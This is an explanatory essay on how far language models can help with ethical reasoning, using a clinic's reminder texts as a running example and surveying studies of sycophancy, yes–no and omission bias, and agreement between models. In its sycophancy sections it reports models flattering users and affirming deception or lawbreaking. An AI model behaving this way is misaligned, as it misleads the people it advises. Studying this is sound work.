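# Using language models in ethical reasoning: which tasks suit them and how people should review their output

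## What ethics work involves and where a language model can help

A language model is an AI system, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, that responds to text with text. Some of the questions people ask these systems are ethical, such as whether a doctor may accept an expensive gift from a junior colleague, or whether it was unreasonable to set a boundary with a friend. Some institutions have set procedures for such questions. Many hospitals have an ethicist or ethics committee that staff can consult about difficult cases, and a research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve research on people. Most ethical questions never reach such a body, and a manager, a nurse or a friend deals with them in passing.

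Ethics work is the series of steps by which people notice, analyse, decide and answer for an ethical question. It divides into five:

1. noticing that a situation raises an ethical issue
2. gathering the facts, and the views of the people it affects
3. weighing what speaks for and against each option
4. deciding
5. answering for the decision afterwards

These steps do not always happen in order, since a fact that turns up late can raise an issue nobody had noticed. Separating them is useful because a language model may do well at one step and badly at the next, and because some steps need a person however capable the model is.

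### An example: the clinic's text messages

A sexual health clinic wants to text appointment reminders to its patients. The draft gives the date, the time and the clinic's name.

Noticing, in this case, means seeing that what looks like an administrative change also raises a moral issue. Phones often show the first lines of a message on the locked screen. A partner or parent who glances at the phone learns that its owner attends a sexual health clinic, which could be dangerous for some patients. One consideration is made up of this fact, that other people can read the preview, and the reason it matters morally, which is that the clinic owes its patients confidentiality and exposure may harm them. Other considerations favour the message as drafted. A patient who forgets an appointment may go untreated and pass on an infection, and a reminder from an unnamed sender looks like a scam.

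Issue-spotting means listing the considerations a case raises without deciding between them. It can miss a real issue, such as the teenager who shares a phone with her mother, or raise a false alarm about something that turns out not to matter, such as charges to patients in a country where receiving a text is free. In a real clinic, the considerations would also be mixed in with irrelevant details such as the supplier's prices, the character limit and the software's default template. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out what matters morally from a description like this.

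The clinic then needs to find out how many patients miss appointments, whether patients gave their numbers for this purpose, how many of them share a phone, and whether a neutral message would work as well. Perspective-taking, or working out how a case looks to each person it affects, helps staff see whom to ask and what to ask about, but they still have to ask. For *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, Kusterbeck (2024) interviewed Benjamin Krohmal, who directs the ethics centre at a Washington hospital. In Krohmal's experience, conversations with patients, their representatives and the clinical team very often resolve a disagreement that seemed entrenched or reveal a fact that changes the answer.

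Weighing is harder to describe, because the considerations often have no common unit. A reminder that names the clinic would help many patients a little but might harm a few a great deal. ASBH's *Core Competencies 3rd edition draft*, a statement of standards from the American professional society for bioethics, traces many such conflicts to values from different domains, including law, professional practice and a person's own idea of a good life. In the clinic's case, kept appointments matter for public health, while a patient with a jealous partner may care most about privacy. Weighing well also involves looking for options that reduce the conflict. The clinic could leave its name out of the message, or ask each patient at registration how they want to be contacted.

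Someone with the authority then decides. Suppose the clinic's lead chooses a message without the name, for patients who have agreed to receive it. Another sensible clinic might choose differently. Months later, a patient complains that her partner looked up the sender's number and found the clinic. Somebody has to explain to her why the clinic thought the wording was safe, repair what they can, change the procedure and perhaps face a regulator. This fifth step can come long after everyone has forgotten the discussion.

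### Considerations, questions and recommendations

If the clinic's manager pastes the draft message into a language model and asks about the message's ethics, the reply may contain considerations ("the preview on a locked screen could reveal that the patient attends the clinic"), questions ("have patients agreed to receive texts at this number?") or a recommendation ("leave out the clinic's name"). A recommendation states what should be done, taking all the considerations together. One reply often mixes all three, but each calls for a different response from the reader.

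The manager can test each consideration on its own. She looks at a phone to see whether the preview shows, asks whether the reason applies to her patients, and discards the item if it does not. But she cannot tell from the list which considerations are missing. A question commits her to very little and is useful only if somebody finds the answer. A recommendation is much harder to check because it combines every consideration with the weight given to each. To test it properly, she has to weigh the considerations again herself, and a single fact that the model did not have (for example, that half the patients share a phone) can overturn it.

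The outputs therefore help with different steps. Considerations help with noticing and give people material to weigh. Questions help with gathering information, though people still have to do most of it. A recommendation bears on the decision. For the fifth step, a model can draft a letter to the patient who complained, but the clinic has to take responsibility for it.

Research on these outputs has concentrated on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts. Twenty-three looked at whether models could identify and weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and only three at whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Nearly all used cases in which the experimenter had already picked out what mattered, which the survey likens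 to doing 99% of the work for the model. In the clinic example, a typical test would tell the model that a partner may read the message and ask what to do, whereas the manager's actual prompt would contain a template and a question about wording, without mentioning the partner.

### Why fluent moral prose is weak evidence

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model predicts well how a very large body of text continues. Further training shapes the continuations into useful answers. Given a prompt, the model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a survey of British family doctors, similarly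 describes chatbots as building their responses from probabilistic patterns learned in training.

Language models are trained on a great deal of moral argument, so they can write a polished paragraph on patient confidentiality. If a human colleague wrote that paragraph, it would be some evidence of care, because it is hard to write one without thinking about the case. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from a model, which can produce equally polished paragraphs for and against naming the clinic within seconds. The model's considerations may still be correct and its recommendation sensible, but the polish is almost no evidence of that, so readers have to examine the facts and reasons themselves.

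Readers also cannot assume that the reasons a model gives produced its answer. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the papers they surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

A language model can answer an ethics question without mentioning that experts disagree about it. *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (Sokol, 2026) describes a multiple-choice scenario in which a doctor has mentioned a "celebrity patient" to a relative. Four professors of medical ethics, all also doctors, agreed that the best course was to disclose nothing more, but they disagreed about the worst. Two chose revealing the name, one chose revealing the name and the condition to a relative who could be trusted, and one chose asking the patient for permission. ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the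 professors on the best course. For the worst, it chose revealing the name and the condition, as one professor had, and explained that this would be a serious breach for which the regulator could punish the doctor. It did not mention that experts might disagree. This was a minor fault at most, since Sokol had asked only for brief explanations, but a clinician reading the answer would have thought the question was settled.

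### From Delphi to general models

Delphi, the first widely used system for moral questions, returned only verdicts. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations and presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short phrase. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Delphi matched the crowd's judgment on 92.8% of the examples kept out of its training. A later version of the paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 79.5% for the general model GPT-4 on the same test. Both figures measure agreement with a particular crowd, mostly educated white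 Americans, and Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on that crowd's other answers.

The public demonstration of Delphi drew over four million queries and much ridicule. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi called it fine to spend $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents, and called the spending wasteful only when the sum reached $15 billion. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi's makers maintained that it only described people's moral judgments and did not prescribe any. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejected that defence, arguing that a model which generates moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The critics seem to be right, since someone who types in a dilemma and reads "it's wrong" has received a verdict, whatever the designers intended.

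General language models now give moral advice, though nobody built them for it. They can list considerations, ask for missing facts and argue a position at length, and Snoswell and colleagues regard them as "artificial moral advisors" already in use. How readily they answer has changed over time. In 2024 the bioethicist Craig Klugman told Kusterbeck that in his informal trials, Google's Gemini declined to conduct an ethics consultation, managed simple cases, became less certain as he added detail, and recommended a human consultation every time. In January 2026 Sokol gave newer models an eleven-scenario test on professional boundaries. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 21. Sokol had dropped the celebrity scenario from the test because the professors disagreed about it, so full marks show that a model agreed with experts on questions the experts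 considered settled.

### How people use them now

The American Medical Association polled nearly 1,700 physicians in early 2026, and 81% reported using AI professionally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*. The most common uses were documenting care and summarising research. The 81% figure doesn't measure how many doctors ask a model ethical questions, but some ethicists encourage them to. Sokol, who teaches clinicians accused of misconduct, recommends ChatGPT in lectures as one source of help, alongside colleagues, ethics committees and the British Medical Association's ethics hotline. A doctor might ask ChatGPT how to respond when a former patient suggests a drink.

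In the interview with Kusterbeck, Krohmal said he thought AI tools were useful for identifying ethical issues and suggesting questions to ask, but that a question about a specific patient should generally go to an ethicist or a committee. His reason was partly privacy, because the details that decide such a case are often ones a clinician should not type into an outside company's system. His position is closer to Sokol's than it may seem, because Sokol's examples concern the clinician's own conduct and don't require patient records.

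Ethicists have been slower to adopt these tools. In *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, Stroud and Sharp (2026) think bioethicists are somewhat more sceptical than other healthcare professionals. For clinical ethics, they first propose support work, such as summarising a patient's record, finding the relevant law and hospital policy, or drafting notes of a family meeting. They expect future systems to offer a second opinion on the ethicist's own reasoning.

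Outside the professions, the best counts come from records of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a sample of one million conversations with the company's model from March and April 2026, and found that in about 6% people sought guidance on what to do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics in these guidance conversations, and four others (health, career, relationships and money) made up 76% of the total. The ethics category probably undercounts moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair would most likely count under relationships. Relationship conversations also had one of the highest rates of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the person asking. Anthropic found it in 25% of them, compared with 9% of guidance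 conversations overall.

In the online discussions that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined, some users valued AI as a partner for thinking through a dilemma that let them step back from their first emotional reaction. Others doubted that an AI system should shape anyone's moral or religious beliefs at all. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) documents more dependent use. In some long conversations, a few of them over 200 exchanges, users kept asking the model whether their spending, dating or career choices were okay, and frequently adopted its judgments as their own standards.

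Whether a language model gives a person considerations or a verdict depends partly on the request. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts on personal matters by the role they give the model. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" makes it an Evaluator, which gives a verdict. "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" makes it a Deliberator, which lays out considerations and leaves the judgment to the user. In two public collections of conversations, over 90% of the prompts that sought a moral judgment or an interpretation of oneself or others asked the model to supply the answer. The paper also analyses about 140,000 messages that 52 American volunteers sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share that asked the model to supply a judgment, interpretation, decision or ready-made text rose steadily over that period.

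Deliberator ranked second among the study's eight roles in the volunteers' own reports, but second to last in their actual messages. When asked how they wanted an AI system to respond to such questions, 24 of the 52 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned towards being told what to do.

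## How reliable language models' ethical recommendations are

Readers who do not know who wrote a piece of ethical advice tend to like a language model's version at least as much as an expert's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer the same letters. They gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would not decide the comparison, and used only letters published after the model's release.

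Three panels judged the answers in autumn 2023: 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School, and 100 members of the public recruited online. Some panellists rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and the ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ detectably. Others saw both answers to a letter, unlabelled, and picked the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time: 59.6% among the public, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the students. Chance would not easily explain the public's preference, but it could explain the other two, and the experts' figure comes from only 11 people.

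A later experiment with 642 online participants tested whether people would accept such advice. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI system such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI system for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both answers with their sources labelled and found GPT-4's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same answers without labels and preferred GPT-4's in 53.7% of cases. Only the labels differed between the second and third groups, so the seven-point gap measures how much the "AI" label reduced preference for GPT-4's answers. The larger jump from 27.4% is harder to interpret, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, because the first group said whom they wanted to hear from, while the others said which text was more useful.

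This evidence has some weight, because a panel of ethicists and clergy would probably have rated GPT-4's advice poorly if it had often been callous or absurd.

### What a usefulness rating measures

Nobody in these studies checked the advice against a correct answer, because the letters don't come with one. A usefulness rating reflects the substance of the advice, but also its clarity, tone and fit with what the reader already believed. Meincke and colleagues say that their participants judged substance and writing together. A reader may also reasonably give the same high rating to two answers that recommend opposite things, such as one that tells the letter-writer to confess and one that tells her to keep quiet.

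In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read GPT-4's advice chose it less often than the first group, who had read none. These were milder problems, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given a clear instruction where GPT-4 was more abstract. Readers seem to prefer definite advice, but advice can be definite and still wrong. The studies found that readers considered GPT-4's advice roughly as good as a respected columnist's, but they do not show how often either is right.

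Research on sycophancy gives a more direct reason to distrust ratings. A Stanford team examined 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in March 2026. According to Futurism, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, and often did so even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In the team's experiments with more than 2,400 people, participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to try to repair it than those who used a less flattering one. They also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

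Some of these participants may have been in the right and had good reason not to apologise, but both groups would have included such people, so this cannot explain the difference in ratings. An exploratory analysis suggests a likely mechanism. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. A user cannot easily notice this during the conversation, because the replies omit the same part of the story that the user left out.

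### Asking the clinic's question in two opposite forms

A sound recommendation should stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Suppose the manager of the sexual health clinic opens two separate conversations, so that the first answer cannot influence the second, and pastes the same draft reminder and facts into each. In the first she asks, "Is it better to include the clinic's name than to leave it out?" In the second she asks, "Is it better to leave the clinic's name out than to include it?"

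| First answer | Second answer | What the manager has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model favours including the name |
| No | Yes | The model favours leaving it out |
| No | No | Nothing she can use, unless the model rates the options as equal |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing she can use, since the answers contradict each other |

One manager asks a model whether naming the clinic in a reminder is better than leaving the name out, and another asks whether leaving it out is better than naming it. If the model tends to answer "no", the first manager removes the name and the second keeps it. Each has a recommendation, probably with a persuasive explanation, and neither has any sign that the wording of the question produced it. The comparison "better than" matters because "Should the reminder name the clinic?" and "Should it leave the name out?" can both be answered "no" without contradiction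 if the clinic may do either.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 leaned towards answering "no" to moral questions, even when a question was reworded so that the consistent answer would be "yes". They called this yes–no bias. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the first of their four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems of cooperation to the models and to 285 Americans. The wording also affected people's answers somewhat, but people did not lean towards "no". The models' bias appeared again in a second study, with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, which used everyday conflicts from an online forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To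 Say No* gives an example of an everyday conflict, in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The typical model answered "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help.

The fourth study looked for the source of the bias by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The bias appeared in the version its developer had tuned to be a good chatbot, but not in the version trained only to predict text or in one further trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot tuning may not explain the bias in other families of models, since the study tested only one, but the explanation fits the sycophancy results. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers, which companies commonly use in this tuning, are not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees only one version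 of a question can't tell whether the model would answer another version differently.

### Omission bias

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models recommended inaction more often than people did. Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In the clinic, a model with this bias would favor whatever the software supplier had set up. It would advise against adding the clinic's name to a template that leaves it out and against removing the name from a template that includes it, even though the risk to the patients is the same in both cases.

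*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind, with 218 scenarios. In one, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both means choosing inaction both times, although the deer suffers on in the first version and dies in the second. Google's Gemma-3-12B gave this pair of answers in 55% of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini in 45% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. Larger models gave it less often than smaller ones from the same family, with Llama 3.1 falling from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion.

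These rates overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which model personas representing different ethical theories disagreed. The average rate was 30% on those scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios they had prepared. All eight models were also small or fairly old by mid-2026. Because "no" meant inaction in both versions of every scenario, a tendency to say "no" would produce the same results as a tendency to avoid acting.

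Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made their answers more consistent. However, a model with little omission bias can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely chose inaction both times, but in 23% of scenarios it chose to intervene both times, which is equally inconsistent about the outcome.

Omission bias also may not always be an error. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they might refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with the friend. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well, so choosing which ones to remove from a model is itself an ethical decision. This defence seems right for the deer, but it is much less convincing for another of Lee and colleagues' examples, in which a model advises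 letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against arranging the same operation if it is not scheduled. The patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are identical, and a booking is not a medical reason. The same objection applies to the clinic's template. Yes–no bias has no comparable defence, because the two questions concern the same choice and differ only in wording.

### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

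Asking a model a question and its opposite can show that wording changed its answer, but not which part of the wording did. A model might answer "no" because it rejects the proposition, because it favours the word "no", or because of where the prompt lists that option. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

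*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses questions designed to separate these influences. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered them in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model could do before answering. The test covered 20 well-known dilemmas in 1.35 million separate trials.

For the clinic case, the design begins with four prompts. Each asks either "Do you approve of naming the clinic?" or "Do you oppose naming the clinic?" and lists the possible answers as either "yes or no" or "no or yes". For each answer order, Huang compares how often the model supports naming the clinic when "yes" expresses support (*p*₊) with how often it does so when "no" expresses support (*p*₋). The difference, *d* = *p*₊ − *p*₋, is 0 if the model's support does not depend on which word expresses it, and −1 if the model answers "no"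 to everything.

If the word itself attracts or repels the model, *d* stays the same when the prompt reverses the printed order. If the position does, *d* changes sign. Two averages therefore separate them:

- word effect = (*d* with "yes" first + *d* with "no" first) / 2
- position effect = (*d* with "yes" first − *d* with "no" first) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest difference, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. With "no" printed first, the difference works out to −0.49. Huang cautions that this estimate is based on fewer usable answers than planned, but an effect of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

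"Yes" is both a word and an act of affirming, so a pull towards it could be towards either. To separate the two, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, then varied which label meant affirmation, which came first, and whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed. Any pull that remains is towards affirming itself. Sonnet 4.5 had almost none (+0.04), so its apparent negativity came from the wording and order of the answers. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna showed little bias in its ordinary yes/no answers (a difference of −0.08), but its pull towards affirming was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. A check that used only opposite yes/no questions would have rated Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 the worst.

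Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects throughout at its maximum reasoning setting, but without reasoning, the word, the position and the label all shifted its answers. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's difference by 0.70. It also halved Luna's tendency to affirm, although Luna's yes/no difference did not change.

Wording has the most influence when the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the chance that a model supports a course of action as σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Here θ is how strongly the model favours the course when it rates the options on a scale, *m* is the effect of the wording, and *s* is how gradually the answer changes. With illustrative values of *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2, a model that strongly favours a course (θ = 0.8) supports it 99.6% of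 the time under one wording and 92% under the other. If the model barely favours the course (θ = 0.05), the figures are 85% and 22%. This makes models less reliable for people seeking advice, who mostly ask about close cases.

Free-text answers fared better. In this part of the study, models read the story and the two possible courses of action, then stated a decision in their own words. Judge models from two different families classified each response. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never disagreed about which side a committed response took. The decisions also closely matched the models' ratings on graded scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. Free-text answers probably did better because there was no "yes", "A" or first option to trigger the models' biases towards certain words, labels and positions.

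Huang's result suggests that free-text answers show more accurately which way the model leans, so the manager does better to ask "What should the reminder say about who sent it, and why?" than to ask for a yes or no. The model's leaning may still be wrong. Because the wording of each story never changed, the study also cannot show whether the model would lean the same way if the same events were described differently.

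### Details that should and should not change the answer

A good adviser's recommendation should depend on the morally relevant details of a case. The philosopher Joshua May, in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week does not affect whether the lie is acceptable, so it should not affect the recommendation.

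Psychological research has found that irrelevant circumstances, such as a smell, can alter people's moral judgments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that irrelevant emotional material shifts models' judgments too. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) found that adding emotions to a situation shifted models' judgments systematically, sometimes in unexpected directions. For instance, remorse made an act more acceptable. Human annotators showed no such systematic shifts. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found significant biases in every model when dilemmas mentioned protected attributes, the personal characteristics that discrimination law covers.

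How a model should respond to other details is less obvious. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and either explicitly stated the good that breaking the rule would do, vividly described suffering, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than the older ones.

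The 132 people who answered a sample of 20 dilemmas shifted in the same direction as the models, so shifting is not in itself a fault. A parent who would smuggle medicine for her own child but not for a stranger isn't confused. People responded most to relationships (12 points) and least to the stated benefits (8 points), whereas most of the models responded most to the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the plain dilemmas was also a poor predictor of whether it would respond to added details as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people on 35% of the plain dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%, yet OpenHermes's shifts over benefits and suffering were closer to people's.

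A manager at the clinic who writes "some patients might object" may get a different recommendation from one who describes a woman terrified of her partner, even though the risk is the same. The second description might bring out something that was understated in the first, or it might only be more dramatic.

### Disagreement between models and stable answers

One possible safeguard is to ask several models. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' answers to 60 short medical ethics cases written for the study, each ending in a yes/no question about a proposed action. The researchers gave every case three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Claude refused one case, which left 59 for comparison.

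Two models picked at random gave the same answer to a case 79% of the time (the raw agreement). Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The models answered "no" in roughly 63% of cases, and two models that answered at random in those proportions would agree about 53% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.55. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the models agreed moderately.

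At least one of the five models dissented in 27 of the 59 cases. Llama-3-8B was the only dissenter in 13 of them, nearly always answering "no". The four larger models were unanimous in 45 cases and split in 14, which better reflects the disagreement a clinician choosing between leading products in 2025 would have seen. Agreement was lowest on research ethics, with a kappa of 0.18, but there were only nine such cases, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

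Each model mostly gave the same answer when a case was repeated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B did so in all three runs of every case they answered, and even DeepSeek-R1, the least stable, did so in 85%. This consistency does not show that the answers were well reasoned. Claude endorsed the proposed action in 25 cases and Llama in 10, so in at least 15 cases the two models consistently gave opposite answers. Where such a question has one right answer, one of the models was wrong in all three runs.

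Repeating an identical prompt is an easy test of consistency, especially because Mitsuyama and colleagues chose settings that reduce random variation. A model that answered "no" to every question would get a perfect score. The researchers asked each question in only one form, so their data cannot show whether Llama-3-8B's answers reflect a cautious view of medicine or just a tendency to say "no".

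Agreement between models is better evidence than one model repeating its answer, but it is not proof. Models learn from overlapping text and may share its mistakes. They can also agree for different reasons. Two of the investigators compared the models' explanations in seven cases where all five had said "no", and found that the main justifications differed materially in two. The study set no reference answers, and its cases, with a median length of 18 words, left out most of what an ethics consultation would uncover. A split between models is probably more useful in practice than agreement, because it suggests that the case may be more evenly balanced than either answer implies.

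The models' own statements of confidence are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a median confidence of 0.95 in these cases, but the study does not show that a model reporting 0.95 is right more often than one reporting 0.75. Research announced by Harvard's Ash Center found that models recognised the structure of dilemmas but resolved them in ways that did not fit the difficulty they had stated. The researchers want models to alert users to competing values instead of issuing confident recommendations.

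### Whether acceptable answers show moral competence

Newer models may give acceptable answers more often, and two of them scored full marks on Sokol's test of professional boundaries. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, argues that such results are not enough. It distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might imitate moral reasoning without any understanding. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. May, one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter that models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and the published commentary on them. A good answer to one of these dilemmas may therefore be little more than recall.

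Snoswell and colleagues reach a similar position from their survey of 69 papers. Fifty-two compared models' verdicts with reference answers, but only 28 assessed whether the verdicts were consistent, and only ten assessed whether they fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Because reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues propose holding models to the standards that citizens of a plural society expect of each other. A model's verdicts should not be clearly unreasonable, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable.

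The core of the argument is sound, because a bias towards answering "yes" or "no" is enough to produce a high score on a moral test. Suppose the right answer to all 50 questions on a test happens to be "no". A model strongly biased towards "no" scores 100%. If the examiners reword the questions so that the right answer is always "yes", it scores close to zero, though its grasp of morality has not changed. The model did answer the original questions correctly, but its score can't show whether moral considerations produced those answers.

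It is less clear how much this matters to someone who just wants good advice, since a thermometer is useful without understanding fever. Haas and colleagues answer that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, and this seems persuasive for ethics in particular. We know what a thermometer responds to and in what range it works. If nobody knows what a model's good answers depend on, nobody can predict which new cases it will get wrong, and ethical cases vary widely. But a long record of good answers to new questions of one narrow kind, checked by people who knew the facts, would also justify some trust in the model on questions of that kind, however it reached its answers.

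The course notes in Stanford's *Moral evaluations* record a student asking whether we could prove moral competence in humans if we held them to the same standard. People do rationalise, and irrelevant things do sway them. But we know from long experience which human abilities tend to go together. A nurse who can explain why a message on a locked screen threatens confidentiality will rarely miss the same problem with a letter left in a shared hallway. This kind of inference is unreliable for models. Sauter and Schirmer found that a match with human judgment on a plain dilemma did not carry over when a detail was added, and Cheung and colleagues found that rewording led models to reverse their answers in ways that people did not.

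This objection leaves open whether models can be competent. May believes that current systems are not but that future ones might be. Haas and colleagues propose tests that still rely on models' behaviour, including new dilemmas that would mislead a model relying on resemblance to familiar ones, and sets of cases in which examiners vary relevant and irrelevant details separately. The objection is therefore to the outputs researchers have collected so far, and a better collection could answer much of it.

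The clinic's manager can try a small version of this herself. She can change the supplier's name or the weekday on which the message goes out, which should not affect the recommendation. She can then add that half the patients share a phone, which should change the recommendation or at least the reasons for it. If the model recommends naming the clinic for the same reasons with and without this detail, its first answer did not depend on who might read the message.

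## Which tasks can tolerate a language model's errors

A model whose answer changes with the wording of a question can still be useful if its mistakes do little harm and somebody notices them. At the sexual health clinic, such a model is fairly safe to use when the manager lists the problems she sees in the draft reminder and then asks it what she has missed. The same model is dangerous when a patient refuses to tell his partner about his infection, and a nurse asks it whether the clinic should tell the partner without his consent and does what it recommends.

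A task tolerates errors well if it passes these tests:

1. the user can recognise an error
2. checking the output costs less than doing the work
3. a false alarm costs only time
4. someone else covers a miss
5. the harm from an error is small and reversible
6. the user keeps the skill
7. nobody has a claim to a human decision

### Recognising errors and paying for the check

People can correct only the errors they notice. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers about working with Claude, and a security engineer described one of Claude's proposed solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way". It looked good, but only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 programming sessions, found that sessions succeeded more often when users knew more about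 the subject. Spotting errors is probably only part of the reason, since experts also give better instructions.

The manager can recognise most errors in her list. If it includes a warning that the preview shows on a locked screen, she can check on a phone. When the nurse reads that the danger to the partner outweighs the patient's confidentiality, she can compare that judgment only with her own weighing of the case, so a proper check takes about as long as reaching a recommendation herself.

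One of the people Anthropic interviewed praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, work out what follows when it is large. In their illustration, a worker gets 75% of tasks right alone and the AI system gets 65% right. A worker who delegates everything, finds a share φ of the system's errors and redoes those tasks gets this share right:

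0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75

Delegation therefore beats working alone only if the worker finds at least 38% of the errors. Checking also takes effort, so a worker who is slightly worse at it than a colleague may reasonably stop checking and pass on whatever the system produces, while the colleague continues to check carefully. The calculation assumes only that workers weigh their own effort and rewards, not that they are lazy or trust the system too much. Their incentives may differ from what the institution needs.

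### What an error costs, and to whom

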